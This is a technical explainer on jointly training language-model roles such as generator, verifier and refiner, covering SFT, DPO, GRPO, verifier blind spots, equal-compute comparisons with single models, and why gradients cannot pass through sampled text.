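# Jointly Training Language Models as Cooperating Roles

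## What it means to prompt a role and to train one

Joint training of cooperating roles is a family of methods for systems that split one task across several calls to a language model. A language model continues its input one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. Developers often chain these calls so that one drafts an answer, another criticises the draft, and another writes the final version. These roles are usually called generator, verifier and refiner. The whole system is called a multi-agent system, even when every "agent" is the same model with different instructions.

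Role prompting means giving one unchanged model different instructions for different roles. It needs no further training, but Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* that the model learned to answer on its own, so as a generator it never adapts to the evaluator that checks it. Post-training, meaning any further training of a pretrained model, can change that. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into imitation of chosen examples, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Most post-training improves one model working alone, while joint training updates two or more roles using the results of their combined work. Research on joint training is young. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through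 Orchestration Traces*, surveyed it up to May 2026 and found that nearly all the selected papers fell within an 18-month window.

### One problem, three roles

Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *MALT*, the first work to train a generator, a verifier and a refiner together, print a small example. Billy has a 12-pack of soda to share equally among his siblings. He has 2 sisters, and twice as many brothers as sisters. How many sodas does each sibling get? (Four brothers and two sisters make six siblings, so 2 each.)

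The generator receives its instructions and the question. Its draft uses x first for the number of siblings and then for the number of sisters, solves 12 = 3x, concludes that Billy has four siblings, and answers 3.

The verifier reads the question and the draft. An untrained verifier took the four siblings as given, divided 12 by 4 again, and approved the answer. A trained one went back to the question, counted four brothers, and recommended changing the answer to 2.

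The refiner reads the question, the draft and the critique. The trained verifier's critique already contains the correction, so the refiner only has to adopt it. If the critique comes from the untrained verifier, the draft and critique both give 3, and the refiner would have to find the mistake itself. A fixed rule then extracts the final number from the refiner's output.

Since every step involves chance, the system as a whole defines a probability for each possible answer $a$ to a question $q$:

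$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_{g,\,v} p_G(g\mid q)\;p_V(v\mid q,g)\;p_R(a\mid q,g,v)$$

Here $p_G(g\mid q)$ is the probability that the generator writes draft $g$ given the question, and $p_V(v\mid q,g)$ is the probability that the verifier writes critique $v$ given the question and that draft. $p_R(a\mid q,g,v)$ is the probability that the refiner, given all three texts, writes a final version whose extracted answer is $a$. The sum runs over every draft and critique the models could write, which is too many to enumerate. In practice, one runs the system and gets a single rollout, consisting of one draft, one critique and one final version.

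Some invented numbers show how the factors interact. Say the generator gets the sodas right half the time, and a correct draft ends in a correct final answer with probability 0.9. A wrong draft ends in a correct answer with probability 0.8 if the critique identifies the error and 0.05 if it doesn't. With a verifier that catches 20% of wrong drafts, the system is right with probability

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times(0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.05)=0.55$$

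If the verifier's catch rate rises to 60% with no extra false alarms, the figure becomes 0.70, even though the generator and the refiner are unchanged. But if the refiner ignores critiques, a wrong draft has a 0.05 chance of being corrected whether or not the verifier flags it, and the figure stays at 0.475 however good the verifier gets. The value of improving one role depends on what the other roles do with its output, which is the basic argument for training them together.

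Under role prompting, all three factors come from one policy $\pi_\theta$. A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over the texts it may write, given its input, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The generator is $\pi_\theta$ with the generator's instructions in front of the question, the verifier is $\pi_\theta$ with other instructions in front of the question and the draft, and so on. Rewriting the instructions changes what the policy reads. Training changes $\theta$. (It would be convenient to push a correction from the final answer straight back through the chain into $\theta$, but the links of the chain are discrete text, which blocks the ordinary way of doing so.)

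### Three ways to change a policy

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is imitation. Someone chooses example inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, and training raises the probability of each token of $y$ given $x$ and the tokens before it, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

This is the same loss as in pretraining, as Lambert notes, except that it leaves out the prompt tokens, so the model learns to respond to questions, not to predict them. For a verifier, $x$ contains the question and the draft, and $y$ is the critique. The training data can therefore include a wrong draft without training the model to write wrong drafts. But SFT has no term for bad outputs, so it can train a verifier on good critiques but can't penalize it for approving a false answer.

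Direct preference optimization, or DPO, adds the bad outputs. Its data are pairs: for one input $x$, a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$. Motwani and colleagues give a pair for the refiner. Marco has 500 trading cards, a quarter of them duplicates, and swaps a fifth of the duplicates for new cards; the draft correctly says he gets 25. One sampled refinement kept the 25. Another repeated the correct arithmetic, then added the 25 cards to the 125 duplicates, subtracted them again, and answered 125. The first becomes $y_w$ and the second $y_l$. The loss, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for human preferences, is

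$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

where $\rho(y)$ stands for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the average runs over the pairs, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the end of SFT. The ratio measures how much more likely a text has become since that copy. Training widens the gap between the preferred text's ratio and the rejected text's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective holds the policy near the reference. The gradient raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. That weighting turns out to matter: when Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without it, the language model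 could degenerate.

Reinforcement learning needs no example texts at all, only a score. With an outcome reward, the score attaches to the final answer and nothing else, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how simple the checking can be: a rule compares the number in a box with the known answer, or a compiler runs a program against test cases. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization, GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each attempt gets an advantage:

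$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts for R1. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only 1 is correct, it gets +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO, the older method, needs a second network about as large as the policy to estimate the expected score, while GRPO uses the group average instead.

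Every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler. The basic extension to several roles, described in *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), follows the same pattern. It runs the whole team several times on one question, computes each rollout's advantage from its final reward, and applies that advantage to every text that any role wrote in the rollout. A verifier that approved a wrong draft therefore gets credit if the refiner happened to fix it.

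### From prompting to joint training

The methods form a ladder, according to how much of the system learns and from what.

1. One model, prompted into every role. No parameters change.
2. One role learns while the others stay fixed. Zeng and colleagues cite AggLM, which trains a model to combine candidate solutions from a generator that, in its main experiments, doesn't change. They also cite Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that can direct large numbers of copies of itself. Moonshot trained the directing role and froze the others, to avoid ambiguous credit and unstable training.
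3. All roles learn offline. The untrained system solves many problems, someone keeps the records, and each role then trains on its own part of them by SFT or DPO. *MALT* works this way.
4. All roles learn online. The system attempts a batch of problems, an update changes the roles, and the changed roles attempt the next batch. Most of the GRPO-based systems belong here.

Moving from offline to online training matters because a verifier trained offline learns from the old generator's drafts but must then judge drafts from the new one, which may fail in different ways. Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that handling unfamiliar data would take repeated rounds of sampling and training. Online training provides those rounds automatically, but each role has to learn to work with partners that keep changing.

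On the second rung, as the toy calculation above shows, training the verifier gains nothing if a fixed refiner ignores it. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a software framework for training such systems, similarly criticizes existing practice for often training only a single model or role and leaving the pattern of interaction unchanged.

Whether the roles share weights is a separate question from the ladder. A role is a place in a workflow with certain inputs, outputs and instructions, rather than a set of parameters. *UnityMAS-O* therefore makes the assignment of roles to models an explicit setting. All roles can share one model, each can have its own, or groups of related roles can share one. When weights are shared, training the verifier and training the generator update the same parameters, and only the input distinguishes the roles. When weights are separate, each role's outputs update only that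 role's parameters. Both arrangements count as joint training. *MALT* starts with a single model that plays all the roles while the records are collected, then trains it into three models.

When roles have separate weights, each usually has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable parameters on top of a large frozen base, rather than a complete model of its own. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), each agent has a private adapter on a common base, and only that agent's own decisions update it, although the whole team receives one reward. The paper argues that in a single shared adapter, the roles' conflicting gradients average out and the agents remain copies of one another. The advantage of sharing is that every role's experience trains the same parameters. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared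 shared and dedicated adapters on a model with 8 billion parameters, with one role that searches for documents and one that writes the answer. The shared adapter did slightly better early in training, but the dedicated adapters finished ahead. This is one model on one kind of task, so it doesn't settle which arrangement is better in general.

### Better than what?

Two questions recur throughout this subject, and papers don't always separate them. The first is whether trained roles perform better than the same roles when they are only prompted. The second is whether trained roles perform better than a single model that gets the same training and uses the same amount of computation when it answers.

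If a role-based system improves after training, that is weak evidence that the roles helped, because training a single model can also produce large gains. R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model trained only by reinforcement learning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, without using roles. A role-based system trained on mathematics problems may likewise improve only because its underlying model has become better at mathematics.

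Computation at answer time also complicates comparisons between role pipelines and single models. The simplest way to use more of it is majority voting, which means running a system several times on one question and returning the most common answer. Voting raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. A pipeline of three roles makes three model calls per answer, and *MALT*, which takes a vote over three passes through its pipeline, makes nine. A fair comparison is with a single model that uses a similar amount of computation, either in several attempts and a vote or in one much longer attempt. Equal training is also hard to define. Eight rollouts of a three-role pipeline produce 24 texts to learn from, while eight rollouts of a single model produce 8, so training on the same number of problems doesn't mean the same amount of training.

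Zeng and colleagues built their experiments around this distinction, and one of their results shows how much the two answers can differ. In their voting workflow, three generators answer independently and an aggregator selects or combines their answers. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, joint training with separate adapters raised the workflow's score from 31.2% to 50.9%, a gain of almost 20 points. The same base model, trained alone by reinforcement learning and allowed a single response, scored 49.9%. The researchers count this as a tie, although the workflow used four responses. In a stricter control, they put the model trained alone into every role of the workflow. This control has the same structure and number of calls as the jointly trained team, and differs only in that its model was not trained within the workflow.

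## What prompted roles achieve without training

Role prompting changes the model's input but not its parameters. The model can produce solutions in one role and objections in another, but both roles rely on the same knowledge and are prone to the same errors and misreadings. If the model wrongly treats a theorem as applicable, an instruction to check carefully adds no new evidence that the theorem doesn't apply.

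### Why a prompted verifier misses errors

If a system keeps sampling drafts until a verifier accepts one, its accuracy in the long run equals the verifier's precision, the share of accepted drafts that are correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define "verifier gain" as this precision minus the generator's accuracy. They studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, with verifiers that were only prompted. Gains were smallest when a model verified its own solutions, somewhat larger when it verified those of another model in its family, and largest when it verified those of a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

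*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured these shared blind spots directly in six small open models, using questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged its own answer in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. To test whether they were simply lenient, the researchers had each model judge the wrong answers of all six, with the source hidden. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced that answer itself. Hiding the original answer and having the model solve the question again didn't help much, because 79.0% of the new attempts repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it.

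Such a verifier adds little. If a generator is right half the time and its verifier accepts every correct draft and 71% of the wrong ones, about 58% of the accepted drafts are correct ($0.5/(0.5+0.355)$). But medical images are a hard case, and in the same researchers' samples, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones.

A prompted verifier has also had no training on the drafts it must judge, and some models' mistakes are harder to spot than others'. On open-ended problems from recent mathematics competitions, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that three verifiers all caught the weakest generator's errors more easily than those of the two stronger ones. One of the verifiers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worst on its own solutions. So a verifier that does well on a weak model's drafts may do much worse on those of the generator it works with.

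Prompted verifiers also haven't been rewarded for criticism that a refiner can use. When Jin and colleagues fed verdicts and explanations back to the model for five rounds, only 1.5% to 5.9% of initially wrong answers ended up corrected, depending on the dataset. Between 66.9% and 96.0% of them were still wrong at the end but had been approved.

Revision can do harm as well. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are correct, $a$ the share of wrong drafts that revision fixes, and $b$ the share of correct drafts that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

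$$(1-p)\,a-p\,b,$$

which is positive only if $p<a/(a+b)$. A refiner that fixes 20% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of correct ones helps a generator that is right 70% of the time and hurts one that is right 90% of the time. The better the generator, the more selective the verifier and refiner have to be.

### What a second call can still add

The simplest benefit is more computation. A verifier call gives the model more tokens, and a second attempt may avoid a chance error in the first. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists other advantages that don't require changing the weights. Several attempts expose competing answers, so the verifier has a specific disagreement to investigate. A separate context lets it concentrate on one claim. The verifier can also look up a source or rerun a calculation, which adds evidence the drafts lacked.

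Passing a draft to a separate role also makes the text appear to come from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from outside. This blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models do have the ability to correct these errors, and inserting a word such as "But" or "However" can trigger it. These findings are compatible with the medical results, where a fresh context left most errors in place, because the two concern different errors. A separate role helps with mistakes that the model knows how to catch, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

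The practical benefit of a fresh context may be modest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines precision with the share of errors found. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference from the fresh session that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session. The experiment is small, and Song discarded one run because its records could not be verified.

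How the roles divide the work matters more than the fresh context alone. In another experiment by Jin and colleagues, the model answered the question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differed, it wrote down the smallest visual difference between them, and a fresh call checked the image for that difference without seeing either answer. This procedure withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. Every call used the same weights, so prompting alone can make a verifier somewhat more selective.

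Newer models often check their own work while solving a problem, so they gain less from a separate verifier call that tells them to check it. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), whose experiments Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) later re-examined in *PACE*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from prompted teams. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that a single model can read, and $M$ a message that another call writes after reading $C$. The message can depend on $Y$ only through $C$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and there are two ways to split up the information that $C$ and $M$ jointly hold about $Y$:

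$$I(Y;C)+I(Y;M\mid C)=I(Y;M)+I(Y;C\mid M)$$

Once $C$ is known, $M$ reveals nothing more about $Y$, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore

$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C),$$

which is the data processing inequality. An ideal reader of the context does at least as well as an ideal reader of the message, and gains nothing from reading both. Passing messages between roles can lose information but can't create any.

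This argument assumes that the single model uses its context perfectly, which real models don't do. The question about Billy's sodas fully determines the answer, so a critique that counts four brothers adds no information in this sense. But the generator got the answer wrong, and the critique would have helped. Factoring is an extreme example, because a large number determines its prime factors, but being told them saves an enormous amount of work. Language models are often limited by computation rather than information, and exchanging messages is one way to do more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a version of the inequality for several agents and notes that it doesn't imply whether teams or single models perform better at equal token budgets. Experiments are needed to compare them.

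### Teams and single models on equal budgets

Tran and Kiela gave single models and teams the same total number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They used Qwen3, a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama, and two Gemini 2.5 models. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, which require a model to chain several facts together. The five team designs included a planner with sequential steps, specialists working in parallel, and a debate in which critics rewrote each other's answers and a judge chose between them. Debate is the closest of these to a generator, verifier and refiner. Averaged over both datasets and all four models, accuracy was:

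| Thinking tokens | Single model | Sequential steps | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.370 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.388 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.423 | 0.420 |

The teams score higher than the single model at 100 tokens, but part of their lead comes from miscounted compute, because Gemini can exceed the token budget. On MuSiQue at that budget, the sequential team running on Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 469 words of visible reasoning, against 124 for the single model. On the two open models, where the limit held, the sequential team led by only about one to three points. From 1,000 tokens upward, the single model has the best average, though debate scored higher with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens (0.470 to 0.419). A prompt that told the single model to consider several interpretations raised its score to 0.455.

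The researchers also tested the premise of perfect context use by corrupting the context. They let Qwen3 reason for up to 1,000 tokens, damaged that reasoning, and had the model answer from what was left. When they replaced 30% of the words with random ones, the single model stayed ahead of the sequential team, but at 70% the team was clearly better. Masking words produced a similar crossover, but deleting them did not. When the researchers added irrelevant sentences, the single model led throughout. The prediction therefore holds for some kinds of damage, but these were artificial corruptions of the model's own reasoning, and they don't show how often ordinary long inputs cause comparable trouble.

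*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) measures inference compute in model calls rather than thinking tokens. The researchers kept a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model frozen and improved only its prompts. The model read records of its attempts, proposed a new prompt, and kept it if validation performance didn't fall. One version of the system had a single executor that chose actions, and another added a planner and a critic that stepped in when progress stalled.

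On 134 simulated household tasks, the unimproved single agent succeeded 65.7% of the time, the improved single agent 75.4% and the improved team 76.9%. The team solved nine tasks that the improved single agent failed, and failed seven that the improved single agent solved, which is no evidence of a difference (p = 0.80). On 80 shopping tasks scored from 0 to 1, the team scored 0.185 and the improved single agent 0.245, but this difference was not significant either.

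The equality in the title applies to the calls used while searching for prompts. At test time the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0, so the team used more computation but still didn't score higher. But with equal search calls, the team got only 64 practice runs, while the single agent got 132. When the researchers gave both the same number of practice runs instead, both scored 73.9%.

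They attribute all of the improvement to the executor, because the search never found a useful new prompt for the planner or the critic. The planner's messages changed the executor's next action 14% of the time, and the critic's did so 41% of the time. But a version in which only the critic's prompt could improve also reached 75.4%, so critics may be more useful than that account implies. The study used one small model, and outcomes differed on 16 tasks, so it can rule out a large advantage for the team but not a small one.

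### Nine studies under one accounting scheme

*PACE* collects 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies, including Tran and Kiela's. On average, the teams' accuracy was 0.032 lower than that of a single model that answers once, 0.051 lower than that of one that answers several times and combines the answers by vote or a similar method, and 0.012 lower than that of one held to a matched resource limit. Each average covers a different set of configurations, so the smaller last gap doesn't mean that matching resources helps teams.

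Comparisons on the same task are more informative. Of 123 cases in which a team beat a single answer, the team lost its advantage in 53 when the single model could also sample repeatedly. In data from Choi and colleagues (2025), for example, single answers were right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote over the agents' five initial answers reached 74.7%, so the debate lost part of the gain from sampling.

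Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also sorts the configurations by what the evidence supports. In 356 of them, a non-communicating baseline that used no more of the measured resource did at least as well as the team. In 51, the team beat a baseline that used at least as much. In the other 109, the team beat every baseline that used less of the resource but was never compared with one that used an equal amount, so the results are inconclusive. Tran and Kiela's own results are close to a tie under this scheme, with a mean of −0.007. Leaving out the sequential design, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi regards as one long train of thought, changes the mean to +0.002.

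These averages don't estimate how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits and one paper supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Results also vary so much between studies that the predicted range for a new study includes a positive effect.

### Where prompted teams might win

In theory, teams have the clearest advantage when their members hold different evidence, because a message can then give its reader new information. *PACE* tests this with five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each of which saw only some of the clues. Debate reached 18.2% accuracy, while voting without discussion reached 1.0% with nearly the same number of tokens. But guessing would have scored 25%, and one copy that saw all the clues scored 92.5%. The untrained agents rarely passed on everything they knew, and all five mentioned all of their private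 clues in only 6% of problems.

An external check, such as running a program's tests, can also help. It lowers $b$ in the revision formula, the share of correct drafts that revision spoils. If tests block nine out of ten harmful changes and let every good one through, the refiner in the earlier example helps any generator that is right less than about 98% of the time. A fair comparison must give the single model the same tests. Combining models that make different errors should also help, as the cross-family results of Lu and colleagues suggest. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama with Qwen, voting barely improved even though the models' errors became less correlated.

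These results don't establish what trained roles can do. The data processing inequality still limits the information in a message after training, but training can change how well a model uses that information. Training could also directly target several of the failures above. A verifier can learn from labelled examples of its own generator's mistakes, and a reward can favour critiques that lead to correct final answers. Dylan and colleagues deliberately excluded such training to isolate the effect of structure and prompts.

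Lu and colleagues found that post-training for reasoning made models less useful for verifying their own work and more useful for verifying the work of other model families. This suggests that as a model gets better at checking itself while it solves a problem, a separate verifier with the same weights may have less to add. The result does not test joint training, however, because the models were trained to solve problems rather than to criticise drafts.

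## Why gradients stop at the text passed between models

Training the roles together requires using the result at the end of the pipeline to update the weights at its start. Inside one neural network, backpropagation does this by applying the chain rule backwards through every operation to compute a derivative for each weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. This requires each operation to respond smoothly to small changes in its input, but choosing a token is a discrete step.

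### Where the chain rule breaks

Suppose a generator can send only two messages, A or B, and sends A with probability 0.5. To sample, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends A if the number is below 0.5. If it draws 0.37, it sends A, and it would still send A with that draw after an update raised the probability of A to 0.51. The refiner would read the same text, and nothing downstream would change. The derivative is therefore zero for this draw, as it is for almost every other draw. The message changes only for draws between 0.50 and 0.51, where it jumps from B to A.

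Those rare jumps matter. If the refiner succeeds 90% of the time after A and 40% of the time after B, switching one rollout in a hundred from B to A raises the average success rate by $0.01\times0.5=0.005$. The average over rollouts therefore has a slope, even though backpropagation through any single rollout gives zero. (If the generator always sent its most probable message, the average would also stay flat until the ranking flipped, so the randomness of sampling helps here.)

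In a real draft, this happens at every token. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems*, trained a team that rewrites a question into search queries, selects documents and writes an answer. They write that an upstream role's output shapes later behaviour "without a direct gradient path". Some systems don't train the language models at all. *Learning What to Retain* (2026) treats its models as a fixed environment and cuts the gradient at every response, so it trains only the small networks that choose which model to call and when to stop.

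### A gradient that doesn't pass through the text

The slope of the average can still be estimated from sampled rollouts. Let $R(a)$ be the outcome reward for final answer $a$. (The subscript in $p_R$ still means the refiner.) The expected reward of the three-role pipeline is

$$J=\sum_{g,\,v,\,a}p_G(g\mid q)\;p_V(v\mid q,g)\;p_R(a\mid q,g,v)\;R(a).$$

Give the generator its own weights $\theta_G$ and differentiate with respect to them. The sum runs over all possible texts, and each text is a fixed object that doesn't depend on any weights. Only the probability $p_G(g\mid q)$ depends on $\theta_G$, so the other factors stay as they are:

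$$\nabla_{\theta_G}J=\sum_{g,\,v,\,a}\nabla_{\theta_G}p_G(g\mid q)\;p_V(v\mid q,g)\;p_R(a\mid q,g,v)\;R(a).$$

The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p_G=p_G\,\nabla\log p_G$. Substituting this puts $p_G$ back into the sum, which turns it into an average over ordinary rollouts:

$$\nabla_{\theta_G}J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\;\nabla_{\theta_G}\log p_G(g\mid q)\big].$$

This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. To use it, one runs the pipeline and multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the generator's draft. SFT would use the same gradient to imitate the draft, so the update is imitation weighted by the reward. The verifier and the refiner affect the generator's update only through the reward. Their derivatives are not needed, so either could be a closed model behind an API, a search engine or a person.

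If the roles share weights, $\theta$ appears in all three probabilities and the product rule adds a term for each role:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_G+\nabla_\theta\log p_V+\nabla_\theta\log p_R\big)\big].$$

A single model that reasons in text before answering has the same discontinuity at each token and is trained with the same formula. Chen and colleagues prove that a pipeline's gradient equals that of one model writing a single long transcript if all roles share weights, a fixed rule builds each prompt, and each prompt contains everything in the earlier text that matters to the role reading it. They acknowledge that the last condition is strong, since many workflows shorten or hide the history.

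### How noisy the estimate is

The two-message generator shows the cost of this method. Let one parameter $\phi$ set the probability of A through a sigmoid, $p=1/(1+e^{-\phi})$, with $\phi=0$ and so $p=0.5$. The expected reward is $0.9p+0.4(1-p)$, and since the slope of a sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, the true gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi}=p(1-p)(0.9-0.4)=0.25\times0.5=0.125.$$

The score, meaning the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen message, is $1-p=+0.5$ for A and $-p=-0.5$ for B. One rollout therefore gives one of three estimates:

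| Rollout | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A, success | 0.45 | +0.5 |
| B, success | 0.20 | −0.5 |
| Either message, failure | 0.35 | 0 |

The estimates average $0.5\times(0.45-0.20)=0.125$, which is the correct gradient. But no single estimate is close to 0.125, and one in five has the wrong sign. The variance is $0.25\times0.65-0.125^2\approx0.147$, so the standard deviation is about 0.38, three times the gradient.

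Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. It leaves the average estimate unchanged because the average score is always zero (here, $0.5\times0.5-0.5\times0.5$). *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends the expected reward as the baseline, which is 0.65 in this example. A success after A now gives $0.35\times0.5=0.175$, and a failure after B gives $-0.65\times(-0.5)=0.325$, so failures also contribute to the estimate. The standard deviation falls to about 0.20. Estimating the gradient with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 235 rollouts without the baseline and 66 with it. GRPO uses the group average as an estimate of such a baseline, and its multi-role versions are discussed later.

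In this example, the remaining noise in the generator's update comes entirely from the refiner, whose random successes and failures change the generator's reward. Averaged over many refiner runs on each message, the reward would be 0.9 after A and 0.4 after B. With the baseline, the estimates would then be $0.25\times0.5$ and $-0.25\times(-0.5)$, both equal to 0.125. Running the partners several times on the same draft removes part of the noise but takes more computation.

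A real draft also has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and one reward multiplies all their scores. Researchers disagree about how much this hurts in practice. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the variance of REINFORCE is not a practical concern in fine-tuning language models, because a pretrained model starts out so strong that destructive updates are unlikely. That argument is about one model learning from human feedback, without the noise added by partners whose outputs also vary. Still, the large gains of R1-Zero show that reinforcement learning on sampled text works. Passing text between roles makes the learning signal noisy and hard to attribute, but joint training is still possible.

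The estimator gives only one number per rollout, indicating whether the draft did well or badly. A derivative through the verifier's input would give a direction of change for every position in the draft. Methods that replace sampled text with something smooth are attractive because they provide this derivative.

### Soft tokens

The most direct repair is to keep the tokens but blur the choice. The Gumbel-softmax method starts from an exact way of sampling. Take the model's raw scores $\ell_i$ for each token, add independent random noise $\epsilon_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, and pick the largest sum. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The method then replaces "pick the largest" with a softmax at temperature $\tau$, which *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) writes, in other symbols, as

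$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\ell_i+\epsilon_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\ell_j+\epsilon_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The next model receives a mixture of token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input) weighted by $y_i$, and gradients can flow back through those weights. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the mixture approaches a single sampled token.

If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, their weights at $\tau=1$ are 0.73 and 0.27, so the verifier reads a blend that written text cannot contain. At $\tau=0.1$ the first weight is 0.99995 and the message is almost ordinary text, but the slope of that weight with respect to its score is only about 0.0005. It would be 2.5 if the two scores were tied. A high temperature therefore gives smooth gradients for the wrong task, because the roles will exchange real tokens when in use, and a low temperature gives gradients that are mostly zero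 and occasionally large. Training usually starts at a high temperature and then lowers it. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that lowering it too quickly severely degraded performance, but that the method worked well with a gradual schedule and was important to the results. That system learns short programs, a much smaller problem than pages of reasoning.

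Straight-through estimation is cruder. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) describes it as sampling a real token in the forward pass and treating the sampling step as the identity function in the backward pass. The receiving model always reads real text, but the gradient is biased. In the two-message example, the true gradient depends only on the refiner's success rates at A and B, which are 0.9 and 0.4. The straight-through gradient depends on how the success rate would change if the input moved slightly from A or B towards a blend of the two. If the success rate changes linearly between A and B, the estimate is correct. If the refiner treats anything near A as A and anything near B as B, the success rate is flat near both messages, so the estimate is zero.

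Both methods also need the two models to share a vocabulary, because the weights $y_i$ refer to entries in the generator's vocabulary and the verifier needs an embedding for each. Copies of one model meet this requirement automatically, but models from different developers usually split text into different tokens. Making the messages differentiable also doesn't make the whole pipeline differentiable, because an outcome reward of 1 or 0 changes abruptly. Training by backpropagation therefore needs a smooth loss at the end, such as the log-probability of a reference solution. Someone has to supply that solution, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the answer.

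### Sending internal states instead

In latent communication, roles pass each other internal states instead of tokens. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) traces the idea to 2016 work on multi-agent reinforcement learning. Foerster and colleagues let small networks exchange real-valued messages during training, so that gradients ran from the receiver back to the sender, and switched to discrete messages afterwards. Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave each network the average of the other networks' hidden vectors and trained all of them by backpropagation. Those networks learned a code from scratch. A pretrained language model already has an internal code, but it was trained to read text, not another role's states.

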